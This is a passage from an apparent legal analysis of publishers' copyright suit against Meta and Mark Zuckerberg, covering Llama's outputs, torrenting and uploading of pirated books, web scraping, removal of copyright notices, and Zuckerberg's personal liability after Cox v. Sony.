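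The nearly 5,000-word sequel to Turow's *Innocent* takes more from its source, using his characters Rusty Sabich, Sandy Stern and Tommy Molto and his fictional Kindle County. Copyright can protect distinctive characters, and Turow has the exclusive right to write or authorize sequels, so a sequel can infringe even if every sentence is new. By contrast, the Watkins Glen travel guide in Becky Lomax's manner seems to copy only a style and a subject, which anyone may use.

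Still, it would be a poor substitute for a Turow novel. Ten chapters in 5,000 words is about two pages per chapter, and the excerpt casts Molto as the lawyer defending Sabich, though he is the prosecutor in Turow's books. Llama's training evidently included information about the characters, but its output gets the story wrong. That information could have come from reviews, so the sequel is little evidence of whether Meta copied the novel.

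### What Llama says about its training

The publishers also quote a Llama output in which a summary of Turow's *Presumed Innocent* is followed by the claim that the model had trained on "a digital version of the book" and could therefore "access and analyze its content." This claim is weak evidence for the same reason as the statement about Becky Lomax's guides. The part about access is also wrong, because a model does not open a stored file of the book when it answers.

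A simple check would be to ask Llama the same question about novels published after its training ended. If it gave the same answer, its answer about Turow would be worthless as evidence.

The publishers' own complaint gives a reason to distrust Llama's outputs about its training. It alleges that Meta programmed the model to output denials that it was trained on pirated or copyrighted data. If so, those denials are unreliable, but it is hard to see why a court should then rely on outputs that admit such training. Proof that Meta programmed the denials would be useful evidence of concealment.

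### Rulings on summaries and sequels

Unlike the publishers, the authors suing OpenAI claim that ChatGPT's outputs infringe their copyrights. They object to its accurate summaries of their books and its outlines for possible sequels, according to Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025). On October 27, 2025, Judge Stein refused to dismiss that claim. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Can’t Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025) reported that he relied on two outputs about novels by George R.R. Martin.

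One was a summary of *A Game of Thrones* that left out many plot twists. Stein still thought it "conveys the overall tone and feel of the original work" by repeating the book's plot, characters and themes, as quoted in IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs* (2025). He concluded that a reasonable jury could find the two substantially similar, the usual test for infringement when the copying is not word for word.

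OpenAI had compared these outputs to the summaries of news articles in *New York Times v. Microsoft*, which Stein had found not substantially similar to the originals. The two rulings are consistent because a summary of a news story mostly repeats facts, which copyright doesn't protect, while a summary of a novel repeats what the novelist made up. By this reasoning, the Schwab outline and the Turow sequel are much stronger examples than the summary of Smith's article.

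The ruling is a limited precedent for the publishers because it doesn't bind Chhabria and Stein decided only that the authors had stated a claim. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Is Winter Coming for OpenAI?* noted that OpenAI could challenge that claim again at summary judgment.

The publishers don't explain why they left out a similar claim, but it would have raised the question of whether Meta or the person who typed the prompt made the copy. The 2025 study by Cooper and colleagues suggests that the case against a developer is stronger when a simple prompt is enough, and weaker when a plaintiff's lawyer has to work hard to get the output. The publishers mostly used simple prompts, but they asked outright for an imitation or a sequel. A court would also have to compare each output with the original, which would be difficult in a class action covering millions of works.

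A German court went further than Stein in *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a suit by a music rights organization. According to Ahmed and colleagues, it found that both the outputs and the memorized text inside the model can be infringing copies. The case was on appeal when they wrote in January 2026. If an American court took the same view of Llama 3.1 70B, Meta could be distributing a copy of *Harry Potter* every time someone downloaded the model, unless fair use covered it. People downloaded the model about 105,000 times from one website in May 2025. American courts have not been receptive to the idea that a model is a copy or derivative of the books it trained on, and the publishers have not made that claim.

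## Downloading, sharing and stripping notices from pirated files

The publishers are suing over how Meta obtained and used its text, not over Llama's output. Kadrey left some of these issues undecided, even though Meta won on fair use. Judge Chhabria has yet to decide whether Meta broke the law by sharing pirated books with strangers. He also had no reason to rule on scraped web pages, because they contained none of the thirteen authors' books.

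### How torrenting works

A person who downloads a book from an ordinary website gets the whole file from one server. Torrenting spreads the job over many users' computers. With BitTorrent, the system Meta used, it goes roughly like this:

1. The downloader's software, called a client, finds other users who are sharing the file.
2. It collects small pieces of the file from several of them at once.
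3. While it is still collecting, it sends pieces it already has to other users who want them. The parties in Kadrey call this "leeching," although the word more often means taking without giving back.
4. Once it has every piece, it reassembles them into a perfect copy.
5. It then keeps offering the finished file to others until the user stops it. This is called seeding.

BitTorrent clients upload by default, but users can often change the settings. The protocol gives priority to people who upload, so someone who turns uploading off can expect slower downloads.

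Torrenting one file can therefore infringe both the reproduction right and the distribution right. Chhabria noted this in his 2025 fair use opinion for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, quoting the Ninth Circuit in *Columbia Pictures v. Fung* (2013). The copying and the distribution each need their own justification. Meta copied a novel to train Llama, but a stranger who received the same novel from Meta probably wanted to read it.

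### What the terabytes measure

The publishers give four figures for the scale of the torrenting in their *Class Action Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial*:

| Amount | What the publishers say it is | Dates given | Source given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 267 terabytes | All the pirated material Meta torrented | None | None |
| Over 81 terabytes | Data Meta acquired via Anna's Archive | None | None |
| 134.6 terabytes | Torrent downloads | April to July 2024 | Meta's logs |
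| 40.42 terabytes | Torrent uploads | April to July 2024 | Meta's logs |

The amounts probably overlap, so adding them up would be a mistake. Meta began downloading Anna's Archive, a collection of pirate libraries, in early 2024, and much of the 81 terabytes may be part of the 134.6.

From April to July 2024, Meta uploaded about 0.3 bytes for every byte it downloaded. The average across all torrent users is one, because every byte one user receives comes from another. Meta's lower ratio is what one would expect if it uploaded files while downloading them but did not keep seeding them afterward. Even so, the 40 terabytes it uploaded is a lot of text to send to strangers if most of it was copyrighted, as the publishers allege.

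It is much harder to say how many works that is. The publishers equate 40 terabytes with 5 million books of 650 pages, or 8 megabytes per book, and 267 terabytes with "hundreds of millions of publications." At 8 megabytes each, 267 terabytes would hold only about 33 million publications. To hold even 200 million, the average publication would have to be about 1.3 megabytes. Both comparisons could be right, because journal articles are shorter than books, but the publishers don't explain why they changed the size.

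File format matters even more than length. The books in Llama 1's training data came largely from Books3 and took up 85 gigabytes, or roughly half a megabyte per book in plain text. At that size, 40 terabytes would hold 80 million books. A scanned textbook, stored as a picture of every page, can be a hundred times larger.

The same work can also appear many times in the downloaded data. Anna's Archive includes LibGen, which Meta had already downloaded, and Meta ended up with at least 666 copies of the thirteen Kadrey plaintiffs' books. Uploading one book to a thousand people adds as much to the upload total as uploading a thousand books of the same size to one person each. The publishers will need lists of files to prove which works Meta copied or shared.

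### One use or two?

The downloading count depends on whether Meta must justify downloading pirated files separately from training on them, and two judges in San Francisco have disagreed on that question. Chhabria assessed Meta's downloads by their purpose, which was training. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge Alsup required Anthropic to justify its pirated library separately.

Alsup decided that training Anthropic's models was fair use but that building a central library from pirated books was not transformative. Perkins Coie's *Court Sides With Meta on Fair Use and DMCA Questions* explains that he also distinguished pirated books from ones Anthropic bought. The law firm adds that Chhabria, by contrast, was unconcerned about a central library even if the company never trained on some of the books. That slightly overstates Chhabria's position, because he had found no evidence that Meta downloaded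 books for anything other than training and related experiments.

The choice between these approaches also affects what counts as market harm. The publishers allege that Meta displaced "legitimate sales" by taking copies it could have bought. The Kadrey plaintiffs made the same argument, and Chhabria answered that the loss of "isolated sales to AI developers" could not outweigh such a transformative purpose. If a court judged the download by itself, there would be no transformative purpose for the lost sales to outweigh. Taking a textbook without paying, just to have a copy, is what copyright most plainly forbids, and the lost sale is an ordinary loss to the publisher. An argument based on lost sales also avoids the circularity problem with lost licensing fees.

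Anthropic's case shows the publishers that a company can win on AI training and still pay heavily for how it got the books. After winning on training, Anthropic still faced a trial over its pirated library. It settled those claims for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026, The Rio Times reported in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). A settlement sets no precedent, and Anthropic's reasons for paying may have included both the risk of enormous statutory damages and doubts about its defense.

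This helps explain why the publishers plead torrenting, web scraping and training as separate counts. If a court followed Alsup, Meta could win on training and still have to defend the downloads. Splitting the counts is not enough to win before Chhabria, though, because he already accepts that downloading and training are different uses. The publishers need either to change his mind or to find copies that Meta made for a purpose other than training.

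The publishers have one promising set of copies. In the fall of 2022, they allege, Meta torrented more than two million publications from LibGen "just for pure exploration to see if there is value" in training on them. Because of "legal limitations," it did not use those copies to train any language model. In 2025 Chhabria treated testing the books as a reasonable first step toward training. The publishers could answer that Meta then planned to license the books if they proved useful, and that a company can buy a copy of a book if it wants to inspect it before licensing it.

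Better evidence may come from a discovery order of October 19, 2026. Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson, who handles evidence disputes in Kadrey and several related suits, ordered Meta to tell three other copyright owners what it did with downloaded works that it never used for training. Meta must also explain how it acquired nine terabytes of pirate-library data that it deleted on or about July 13, 2023, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen* (2026). The authors had filed Kadrey that month, so their lawyers will want to know why Meta deleted the data. But the deletion could also help Meta by making it look less like Anthropic, which intended to keep its pirated books permanently.

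### The uploading claim that survived Kadrey

The thirteen authors did not originally accuse Meta of uploading anything. Chhabria let them add an uploading claim in January 2025 and ordered Meta to give testimony on seeding. PayAuthors' *Judge lets authors amend their complaint against Meta to add claims* (2026) reports that he did not blame them for the delay, noting that an earlier reference to torrenting in the case had indicated that Meta was not doing it. The claim was too new for him to decide when he ruled on fair use in June 2025.

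By then it was clear that a Meta engineer had written a script to prevent seeding, but the script apparently did not stop uploads during a download. The authors argued that Meta must therefore have uploaded at least some of what it torrented, and that it chose not to prevent this because doing so would have slowed its downloads. The script doesn't quite fit the publishers' complaint, which alleges that Meta never disabled BitTorrent's default distribution settings on any of the pirate sites. Unless Meta used the script only some of the time, the publishers have probably overstated this.

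#### What Meta's witness said

In August 2026 James Beldock testified on Meta's behalf about torrenting. He said that Meta does not know how much data it uploaded and that its expert would estimate the amount from cloud billing records and other logs. According to PayAuthors' *Meta's torrenting witness, now public* (2026), he also said that the engineers who ran the torrent scripts did not understand the upload settings and that any distribution was unintentional. Meta had no policy on BitTorrent until 2025.

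An engineer may have misunderstood a particular setting, but that is a limited defense to the uploading claim. Copyright infringement does not require intent, so a company that sends out a book by accident can still be liable. Intent does affect how much the company may have to pay, and it matters for contributory infringement. On intent, the publishers quote a Meta employee who understood in April 2023 that torrenting meant "sharing the content outside" and that this "could be legally not OK." They also allege that Meta hid its internet addresses so that nobody could trace the torrenting to its servers.

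Beldock also testified that he had reviewed a notebook showing that one engineer downloaded about 7 million LibGen files directly in 2023, from its fiction and "SciTech" collections, while torrenting SciMag, the collection of journal articles. Direct downloads involve no uploading, so if this was the general pattern in 2023, Elsevier would have a better distribution claim for that year than Hachette or Macmillan. The trade publishers would have to rely more on the LibGen torrents of 2022 and the Anna's Archive torrents of 2024.

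Beldock also said that two people torrented LibGen at around the same time, one in the United States and one in Paris. American copyright law generally does not cover copying done entirely abroad, so Meta may argue that some of the torrenting falls outside the case.

#### Is uploading fair use?

One of Meta's defenses, which it raised in 2025, is that even if it uploaded some of what it downloaded, the uploads did not necessarily include the authors' books. Server records or file lists may show whether they did.

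Meta may also have a defense based on how torrenting works. Chhabria mentioned one, without spelling it out, in a March 2026 order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that allowed the authors to add their contributory infringement claim. Meta would presumably argue that it sent each stranger only pieces of a file and never a whole book. The strength of that argument would depend partly on the size of the pieces, since a piece of a few megabytes could contain an entire novel in plain text.

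Meta's most ambitious defense is that the uploading was itself fair use. Van der Sar's *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense* quotes Meta as calling the uploading "part-and-parcel" of getting books for training and "an inherent characteristic of the BitTorrent protocol." Meta says torrents were generally a more efficient and reliable way to get the data, and the only way to get Anna's Archive in bulk.

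This argument logically extends Chhabria's approach to downloading. If he judges a download by its ultimate purpose, Meta can ask him to judge an unavoidable side effect of the download in the same way. In 2025 he left a little room for this, writing that distribution must be considered independently of reproduction "unless, maybe," Meta could not acquire the books without distributing them. But he added that this did not appear to be the case, because testimony indicated that Meta could have changed the settings.

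Several facts make it harder for Meta to argue that it had no choice. Its own engineer tried to stop the seeding, and the 7 million direct downloads suggest that Meta could have gotten much of LibGen without torrenting, if more slowly. Meta's argument is stronger for Anna's Archive, but even if it had to use torrents there, it did not necessarily have to upload. The publishers unintentionally help Meta on this point by writing that BitTorrent's design "ensures" that users begin sharing a file "the instant they start downloading it," which is close to what Meta says.

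Even if uploading was unavoidable, the fourth fair use factor would remain a serious problem for Meta. Chhabria wrote in 2025 that if Meta had helped other users get books without paying, there was no indication that those users wanted them for any fair use. A stranger who receives a complete novel doesn't need to buy it. The same direct substitution decided the case against the Internet Archive, and the publishers would not need a theory of market dilution to prove it. Meta might reply that the files were already circulating and that the strangers would have gotten them from someone else. The rule about widespread conduct weakens that reply, because a judge has to consider what would happen if every AI company did the same.

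#### The search for records

Three other copyright owners suing Meta before Chhabria tried to test Meta's "inherent characteristic" argument by asking OpenAI and Anthropic how they had torrented. The owners are Chicken Soup for the Soul, the academic publisher Cognella, and the journalist John Carreyrou's company Cambronne. They reasoned that if a rival had turned uploading off, Meta could have done so too. Hixson refused the request, writing that Meta's assertion "can be tested by examining the BitTorrent client itself," which an expert can do without anyone's logs.

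He was more willing to order records from Meta. On September 11, 2026, he required it to hand over the command histories, logs of what operators typed, for every server it had used to torrent. Van der Sar notes that these may show how Meta installed its torrent client and whether anyone changed the upload settings. By October 6, the authors said they had received none and asked the court to make Meta say whether it had deleted any. Meta said it was still searching, according to PayAuthors' *Authors say Meta has produced no server command logs from its torrenting* (2026). Hixson's order of October 19, which also covers a suit by Entrepreneur Media, requires Meta to name who decided to download by torrent and who decided whether or how to seed.

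These rulings all concern evidence. Under the schedule Chhabria set in March 2026, the authors' opening brief on distribution is due on December 11 and Meta's response a month later. His decision would not bind the publishers, who are not parties to Kadrey, but it would show them how he views the uploading before he has to rule on their distribution count.

A pornography studio is also suing Meta, accusing it of downloading films to train AI. In June 2026 a California federal judge refused to dismiss the suit, finding that the studio had alleged enough to infer a "coordinated effort" by Meta to gather data, according to Law360's *Meta Must Face Porn Studio's IP Suit Over AI Training*. The publishers can probably at least survive a motion to dismiss, since they can quote Meta's own employees.

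### Web scrapes

The publishers' count over web data has no equivalent in Kadrey and could reach much further than the torrenting counts. It starts with Common Crawl, which publishes a new snapshot of the web about once a month. Meta filtered these snapshots into CCNet, which made up 67% of the training data for Llama 1. C4, Google's filtered version of Common Crawl, made up another 15%, for a total of 82%. Chhabria wrote in 2025 that about two-thirds of the data came from Common Crawl, which seems to leave out C4.

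According to the publishers, Meta infringed their copyrights each time it downloaded a snapshot that contained their works, and again when it filtered the text and saved it as new files. They say that C4 includes pages from Z-Library and at least 27 other sites that the U.S. government has identified as markets for piracy and counterfeits. But they also object to text from Scribd, the third-largest site in C4. Scribd has licenses for its books and charges readers for access, so a book there is not a pirated copy. The publishers allege that Common Crawl got around the subscription and Meta copied the text it collected.

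A company worried about the torrenting counts could buy its books instead of using LibGen, but it could hardly build a competitive language model without the web. The publishers are suing only over books and journal articles, but their reasoning would apply equally to blogs, recipes and product reviews, because copyright automatically protects almost anything original that people write online. If downloading a web snapshot infringes regardless of what the company does with it, as the publishers argue, university researchers who download Common Crawl would also need a fair use defense for the download alone.

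For the same reason, some of the evidence in this part of the complaint is less damning than it sounds. The publishers call it telling that Meta removed menus and cookie warnings from CCNet but not copyrighted content. Removing all the copyrighted content would have left little of the dataset. They also note that the copyright symbol appears more than 200 million times in C4. Many websites print that symbol at the bottom of every page, so the count is evidence that C4 contains copyrighted text, which nobody doubts, but not that it contains books.

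The publishers' more specific allegations will need checking, because a page from a pirate site might contain a whole book or only its title and a short description. The publishers allege that their works are on Scribd and in C4, but they do not match particular passages in C4 to the 27 sample works they list. C4 is publicly available, so an expert should be able to search it for those works.

Even if the works are there, this kind of download will be harder to separate from training than the downloading of pirated books. The Ninth Circuit has twice sided with search engines that copied images from the web, in *Kelly v. Arriba Soft* (2003) and *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2007), and both times the judges considered what the copying was for. Common Crawl is also an open project run by a nonprofit, so using it is weaker evidence of bad faith than using a library Meta knew to be pirated. And Alsup's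 distinction between bought and pirated books doesn't clearly settle how to treat a page that anyone could read for free, or a licensed book that a scraper took from behind a paywall. This count therefore probably depends more than the torrenting count does on whether training was fair use.

### Deleted copyright notices

The publishers' last count concerns the removal of copyright management information (CMI), such as copyright notices and authors' names. Federal law forbids intentionally removing CMI while knowing, or having reason to know, that doing so will "induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal an infringement." The publishers allege that Meta wrote scripts to delete CMI from the beginning and end of books from LibGen, and that it also deleted CMI from every book in Books3.

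The Kadrey plaintiffs made much the same claim. Chhabria denied a motion to dismiss it but ruled for Meta on June 27, 2025, because he had found fair use and so there was no infringement to conceal. He did not need to decide why Meta had removed the notices.

The publishers argue that Meta stripped CMI from the pirated books to hide its use of them. They say Meta left CMI on public-domain books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, even though it trained Llama on both at the same time. If Meta had merely been cleaning its data, they argue, it would have treated all the books alike.

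This is reasonable evidence of intent, but it has other possible explanations. Engineers often write a separate script for each source because the files come in different formats. The publishers also quote a manager on the Llama team who said that Meta sometimes removed copyright text "as part of common cleaning because it is very repeated across datasets." That sounds like routine work, and it has a technical purpose, because a model tends to memorize text that appears many times in its training data. A fair test would be whether Meta's scripts removed other repeated text from the pirated books, such as tables of contents, and left similar text in the Gutenberg books.

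The publishers' argument that Meta deleted copyright notices to hide its use of pirated books is stronger for LibGen than for Books3. The publishers allege that Meta's staff agreed never to reveal that LibGen was used in training, and a model that printed copyright pages from LibGen's books might have revealed this. Meta named Books3 as a source when it released Llama 1 in February 2023, so deleting the notices would have done little to hide Meta's use of those books at the time.

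Even proof of a cover-up would not overcome the reason the Kadrey plaintiffs lost. The Gutenberg comparison concerns what Meta wanted to hide, whereas Chhabria's ruling was that Meta had no infringement to hide. The publishers first have to establish an infringement, and then connect the missing notices to it:

- If the training was not fair use, the connection is fairly direct. Without the notices, Llama is less likely to produce text that identifies the books it trained on, and copyright owners have more trouble finding out.
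- If only the downloads were unlawful, the publishers could argue that Meta stripped the notices to hide where its training data came from.
- If only the uploads were unlawful, the connection is weak. BitTorrent checks each piece against the original file, so Meta would have been uploading the books with their notices intact. It deleted the notices from copies it kept for itself.

Other plaintiffs have had trouble with this kind of claim. In August 2026, a California federal judge dismissed a 3D artist's suit accusing Meta of removing CMI from art used to train AI, though the artist may try again, according to Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now*. The publishers can point to more, including the alleged scripts and the employees' messages about LibGen. They may soon have Meta's explanation too, because Hixson's October order requires the company to answer questions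 from Chicken Soup for the Soul, Cognella and Cambronne about how it removed CMI from their works.

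## The claims against Mark Zuckerberg

The publishers name Mark Zuckerberg as a defendant in every count except the one over copyright management information. The Kadrey authors sued only Meta, although their lawyers questioned Zuckerberg under oath in December 2024.

### Two routes to personal liability

A corporate officer who takes part in a wrong or orders it is personally liable, even if he acted entirely for the company. Running a company that infringes copyrights is not enough by itself to make the chief executive liable. The Ninth Circuit applied this rule to an unfair competition claim in *Committee for Idaho's High Desert v. Yost* (1996), and courts also use it in copyright cases. The first four counts, for direct infringement, depend on this rule. The publishers allege that Zuckerberg authorized and directed the copying and was "a primary actor" in it. They don't claim that he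 downloaded anything himself.

Zuckerberg may answer that this is too remote for direct infringement. In *Perfect 10 v. Giganews* (2017), the Ninth Circuit held that a direct infringer must directly cause the copying, and that operating a system other people use to copy is not enough. An order to copy particular books is a much more direct cause than operating a system, so this defense would depend on whether he gave such an order.

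Zuckerberg has defeated personal claims before. In *Mark Zuckerberg's Motion to Dismiss Pursuant to Rule 12(b)(6)* (2023), he asked the same California court to dismiss claims over social media's effects on young users. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers did so in 2024, reasoning that control over a company is not enough for personal liability. Those claims did not involve copyright, but the publishers face a similar problem. They stress that Zuckerberg is Meta's founder, chairman, chief executive and controlling shareholder, with "ultimate control and authority" over Llama, but that probably won't suffice unless they can also tie him to particular decisions.

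The publishers plead contributory infringement only for the two torrenting counts, as a fallback if Zuckerberg is not found to be a direct infringer. They have no such fallback for web scraping or training, so those claims against him fail if he did not infringe directly. They also did not plead vicarious infringement, which applies to people who profit directly from an infringement they had the power to stop. That is a little surprising in a suit against a controlling shareholder, though it would be hard to show how much he gained from any particular download.

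### What he allegedly did

Most of the evidence about Zuckerberg concerns the spring of 2023, when Meta stopped trying to license books and went back to LibGen. The *Class Action Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* mixes details from inside Meta with the publishers' own conclusions. The table separates the two.

| Date | Details the publishers give | What they conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Zuckerberg "demanded a solution" when engineers could not find enough training text | His demand ultimately led Meta to pirate books |
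| Early April 2023 | Staff "escalated" the choice between licensing and piracy to him, and the business development team then received verbal instructions to stop licensing | Meta stopped on his personal instruction |
| April 2023 | An employee in New York wrote or said that a decision to torrent from a pirate site came "[a]fter a prior escalation to MZ" | He approved the torrenting |
| Spring 2023 | An employee testified that he had compared LibGen with a publisher's catalogue | Zuckerberg, knowing what LibGen contained, told Meta to use it |
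| 2022 to 2024 | Meta torrented over 267 terabytes in all | He and other executives authorized all of it |

The publishers sued before Meta had to give them any documents, so the internal messages and testimony must come from earlier litigation, mainly Kadrey. Entrepreneur Media also drew on Kadrey filings when it alleged in its own suit that Zuckerberg had authorized the LibGen download.

The conclusions are inferences, some stronger than others. "After a prior escalation to MZ" is good evidence that someone took a question to Zuckerberg, but it doesn't show what the question was or how he answered. Still, employees don't usually ask the chief executive for a decision and then do what he forbids, so it is reasonable to infer that he approved something. It is less clear that he gave the instruction to stop licensing. The publishers attribute it to him personally near the start of the complaint,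 but they never identify who gave it in their detailed account. Because the instruction was verbal, they may need a witness who heard it.

The dates are a bigger problem for the publishers. They allege that employees took the question to Zuckerberg "[p]rior to torrenting," but by their own account Meta had already torrented LibGen in 2022 and Books3 before it released Llama 1 in February 2023. An escalation in April 2023 cannot have authorized either download. The undated demand for a solution might have come earlier, but asking engineers to solve a shortage of text is not the same as telling them to steal it. The publishers also quote no message connecting Zuckerberg to the Anna's Archive downloads of 2024. If he did approve those, it would look especially bad because the Kadrey plaintiffs had already been suing Meta for months.

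### Meta's answer, and Zuckerberg's

At the 2024 deposition, a lawyer asked Zuckerberg whether he had heard of LibGen, and he answered "No," according to Meta's *Administrative Motion to Quash Apex Deposition* (2026). Meta says he also denied knowing that any employee had torrented works to train its models or removed CMI, and repeatedly testified that he did not know or remember the details of its licensing agreements. This is Meta's summary of his testimony. Meta offered to give the court transcript excerpts but attached none.

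His testimony doesn't necessarily contradict the "MZ" message. Someone may have asked him whether Meta should keep trying to license books, or whether it could use a certain dataset, without naming LibGen or explaining how the engineers would get it. Not knowing this would help him most on the contributory count, which requires intent. Ignorance is not a defense to direct infringement, but a vague approval would be weaker evidence that he directed the copying. A jury could also disbelieve his testimony.

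Italie (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *James Patterson, Biden publishers say Mark Zuckerberg 'personally authorized' copyright infringement*, that Meta promised to "fight this lawsuit aggressively." In the quoted parts of its statement, Meta defends AI training as fair use and doesn't mention Zuckerberg.

Meta had been more specific a week earlier in its answer to Entrepreneur Media's complaint. Meta (2026) admitted that it had downloaded LibGen data, both directly and by torrent, and had trained some Llama models on it, but did not admit that Zuckerberg had authorized this. PayAuthors reported that Meta's torrenting witness testified in August 2026 that the company has no record of who approved LibGen. The lack of a record could help either side, because the publishers have no written approval from Zuckerberg and Meta has none from anyone else. In October, Judge Hixson ordered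 Meta to name the people who decided to torrent, which may settle the matter.

### What *Cox v. Sony* requires

Six weeks before the publishers sued, the Supreme Court made contributory infringement harder to prove. In *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, record companies had won a $1 billion jury verdict against Cox, an internet provider, over its subscribers' illegal music sharing. The Court ruled 9–0 for Cox on March 25, 2026, according to SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*.

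Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that a provider is liable for a user's infringement "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement," as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. A copyright owner can prove that intent in two ways:

- The provider induced the infringement, meaning that it actively encouraged it.
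- The provider sold a service tailored to infringement.

Many courts had previously held defendants liable if they knew about an infringement and materially contributed to it. Law professor Tyler Ochoa writes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the Court "seemingly rejected" that standard. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but would have kept the older test, according to *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026), a summary by the American Intellectual Property Law Association.

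Zuckerberg did not sell Meta a service, so the publishers need to prove inducement. They seem to have written the fifth count to meet that requirement. They allege that he "actively encouraged" Meta to download and distribute their works by "authorizing, approving, and/or directing" the torrenting, and they ask for an injunction to stop him from "inducing infringement."

If he directed the torrenting, that should satisfy *Cox*, because a chief executive who tells employees to take books from a pirate library intends them to do it, unlike an internet provider that keeps serving customers it suspects of piracy. It is less clear whether approving the torrenting would be enough. If the engineers asked for permission and would not have gone ahead without it, his approval looks a lot like encouragement. If he merely learned of the plan and did not object, the publishers would have to rely on his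 knowledge alone.

On a motion to dismiss, a judge can disregard bare conclusions in a complaint, and "actively encouraged" is close to one. The facts behind it are the escalation, the end of licensing and the return to LibGen, all within a few weeks. Those facts are probably enough at this stage, when the publishers need only a plausible account. At summary judgment, the publishers would need evidence of what Zuckerberg said.

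An early ruling against NVIDIA suggests that courts will look for specific acts. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox*, NVIDIA argued that its toolkit for building AI models was a general-purpose product, much like Cox's internet service. The court let the contributory infringement claim proceed because of one alleged feature, a set of scripts that downloaded a dataset containing copyrighted books. By the same logic, Zuckerberg's general push to improve Llama would matter much less than a decision about LibGen.

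### The authors' contributory claim

The Kadrey authors' contributory infringement claim, which concerns Meta's uploads to other torrent users, does not involve Zuckerberg. The authors could still win on it if Meta defeats their distribution claim by showing that it never sent anyone a whole book, because sending part of a book may help someone assemble a full copy.

Chhabria let the authors add the claim on the same day the Supreme Court decided *Cox*. In his order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he wrote that their lawyers had "no excuse" for not adding it in November 2024, when they first made the uploading allegations. The lawyers blamed Meta for producing evidence late, an explanation he called "a bunch of doubletalk." They apparently thought of the claim only after seeing it in Entrepreneur Media's suit.

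The judge "reluctantly granted" the request for two main reasons. First, if he later certified a class and Meta won a trial on distribution, class members might lose the right to bring the contributory claim, through no fault of their own. Second, the change would hardly harm Meta, which already had to defend against the same claim by Entrepreneur Media on the same schedule.

MLex noted that the new claim had "collided almost immediately" with *Cox*. Within a week, Chhabria also refused to dismiss Entrepreneur Media's version of the claim. His opinion did not cite *Cox* and dealt largely with Meta's knowledge rather than its intent, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Chhabria denies Meta's motion to dismiss Entrepreneur Media's contributory infringement claim* (2026) pointed out. It is therefore unclear how he reads the Supreme Court's test, which he will probably have to apply to Zuckerberg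 too.

Intent should be easier for the publishers to prove than for the authors. The authors must show that Meta wanted strangers to infringe, while Meta says it wanted the books for itself and uploaded them by accident. The publishers accuse Zuckerberg of encouraging Meta's own torrenting. Meta admits to the torrenting, at least for LibGen, so the publishers' difficulty is proving that Zuckerberg was involved.

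### The order to testify again

In August 2026 Chhabria ordered Zuckerberg to testify in four other copyright suits over Meta's AI, brought by Entrepreneur Media, Chicken Soup for the Soul, Cognella, and Cambronne with co-plaintiffs. The order did not cover the publishers' suit, which was still in Manhattan.

Meta relied on the apex doctrine, which protects top executives from depositions meant mainly to harass them. Under the version Meta cited, a party that wants to question an executive must show that the executive has unique firsthand knowledge and that the party has already tried less intrusive sources. Meta argued that Zuckerberg had no such knowledge and had already testified for four and a half hours in Kadrey. The plaintiffs wanted to ask him about willfulness, licensing and Project Vellum, which they described as an "industrial-scale program of scanning physical books." Meta said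 other employees knew more about all three topics. If Zuckerberg had to testify, Meta wanted his deposition limited to two hours and held after most of the other witnesses had testified.

Chhabria denied the motion on August 11, according to Mealey's in *Judge Says Mark Zuckerberg Must Sit For Deposition In AI Copyright Cases* (2026). He adopted the reasons in the plaintiffs' briefs without adding his own. The plaintiffs had argued that Zuckerberg has firsthand knowledge of company decisions about AI development, Law360's *Zuckerberg Must Sit For Deposition In AI Copyright Suits* reported. Hixson had reached a similar conclusion in September 2024, before the first deposition. He found enough evidence that Zuckerberg was the "chief decision maker and policy setter" for Meta's generative AI, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Meta Fails to Block Zuckerberg Deposition in AI Copyright Suit* (2024).

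These rulings help the publishers less than they might seem to, because a judge can find that an executive probably knows something useful without finding that he did anything wrong. The new deposition was due by August 26, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Mark Zuckerberg will be deposed again* (2026), but public reports do not make clear whether it took place.

### What naming him adds

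The publishers could have tried to question Zuckerberg without suing him, as the other plaintiffs did. But as a defendant, he must also answer written questions and document requests himself, including requests for documents that he holds and Meta does not. He would also have a harder time arguing that a deposition is harassment, because the case is partly about his own conduct.

Zuckerberg's role could also affect damages. If infringement is willful, the maximum statutory award rises from $30,000 to $150,000 per work. Proof that Meta's chief executive knew the books were pirated and approved their use would be strong evidence of willfulness. But the publishers could use that proof against Meta even if he were not a defendant, and they already have messages from employees who called LibGen illegal. Suing him as well does not double the award, because defendants who are jointly liable for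 infringing the same work owe one award between them, which Meta can presumably pay without his help.

Naming Zuckerberg probably encourages a settlement. He could face a personal judgment and a public trial about what he knew, and he controls the company that would decide whether to settle. The publishers drew attention to his role by putting his name in the headline of their announcement, *Publishers and Authors File Class Action Lawsuit Against Meta and Zuckerberg* (2026).

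Naming Zuckerberg as a defendant cannot change whether Meta's copying was fair use. Both theories of his liability require an infringement, so he cannot be liable for ordering downloads or training that the law allowed. An order from him might be evidence of bad faith, but Chhabria doubts that bad faith matters to fair use, and the order would not show that Llama caused anyone to lose a sale.

Meta's fair use defense looks weakest on uploading, but the publishers also have the least evidence against Zuckerberg on that point, because he could have approved the use of LibGen without knowing that torrenting would send its books to other people.

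## The publishers and the class they want to represent

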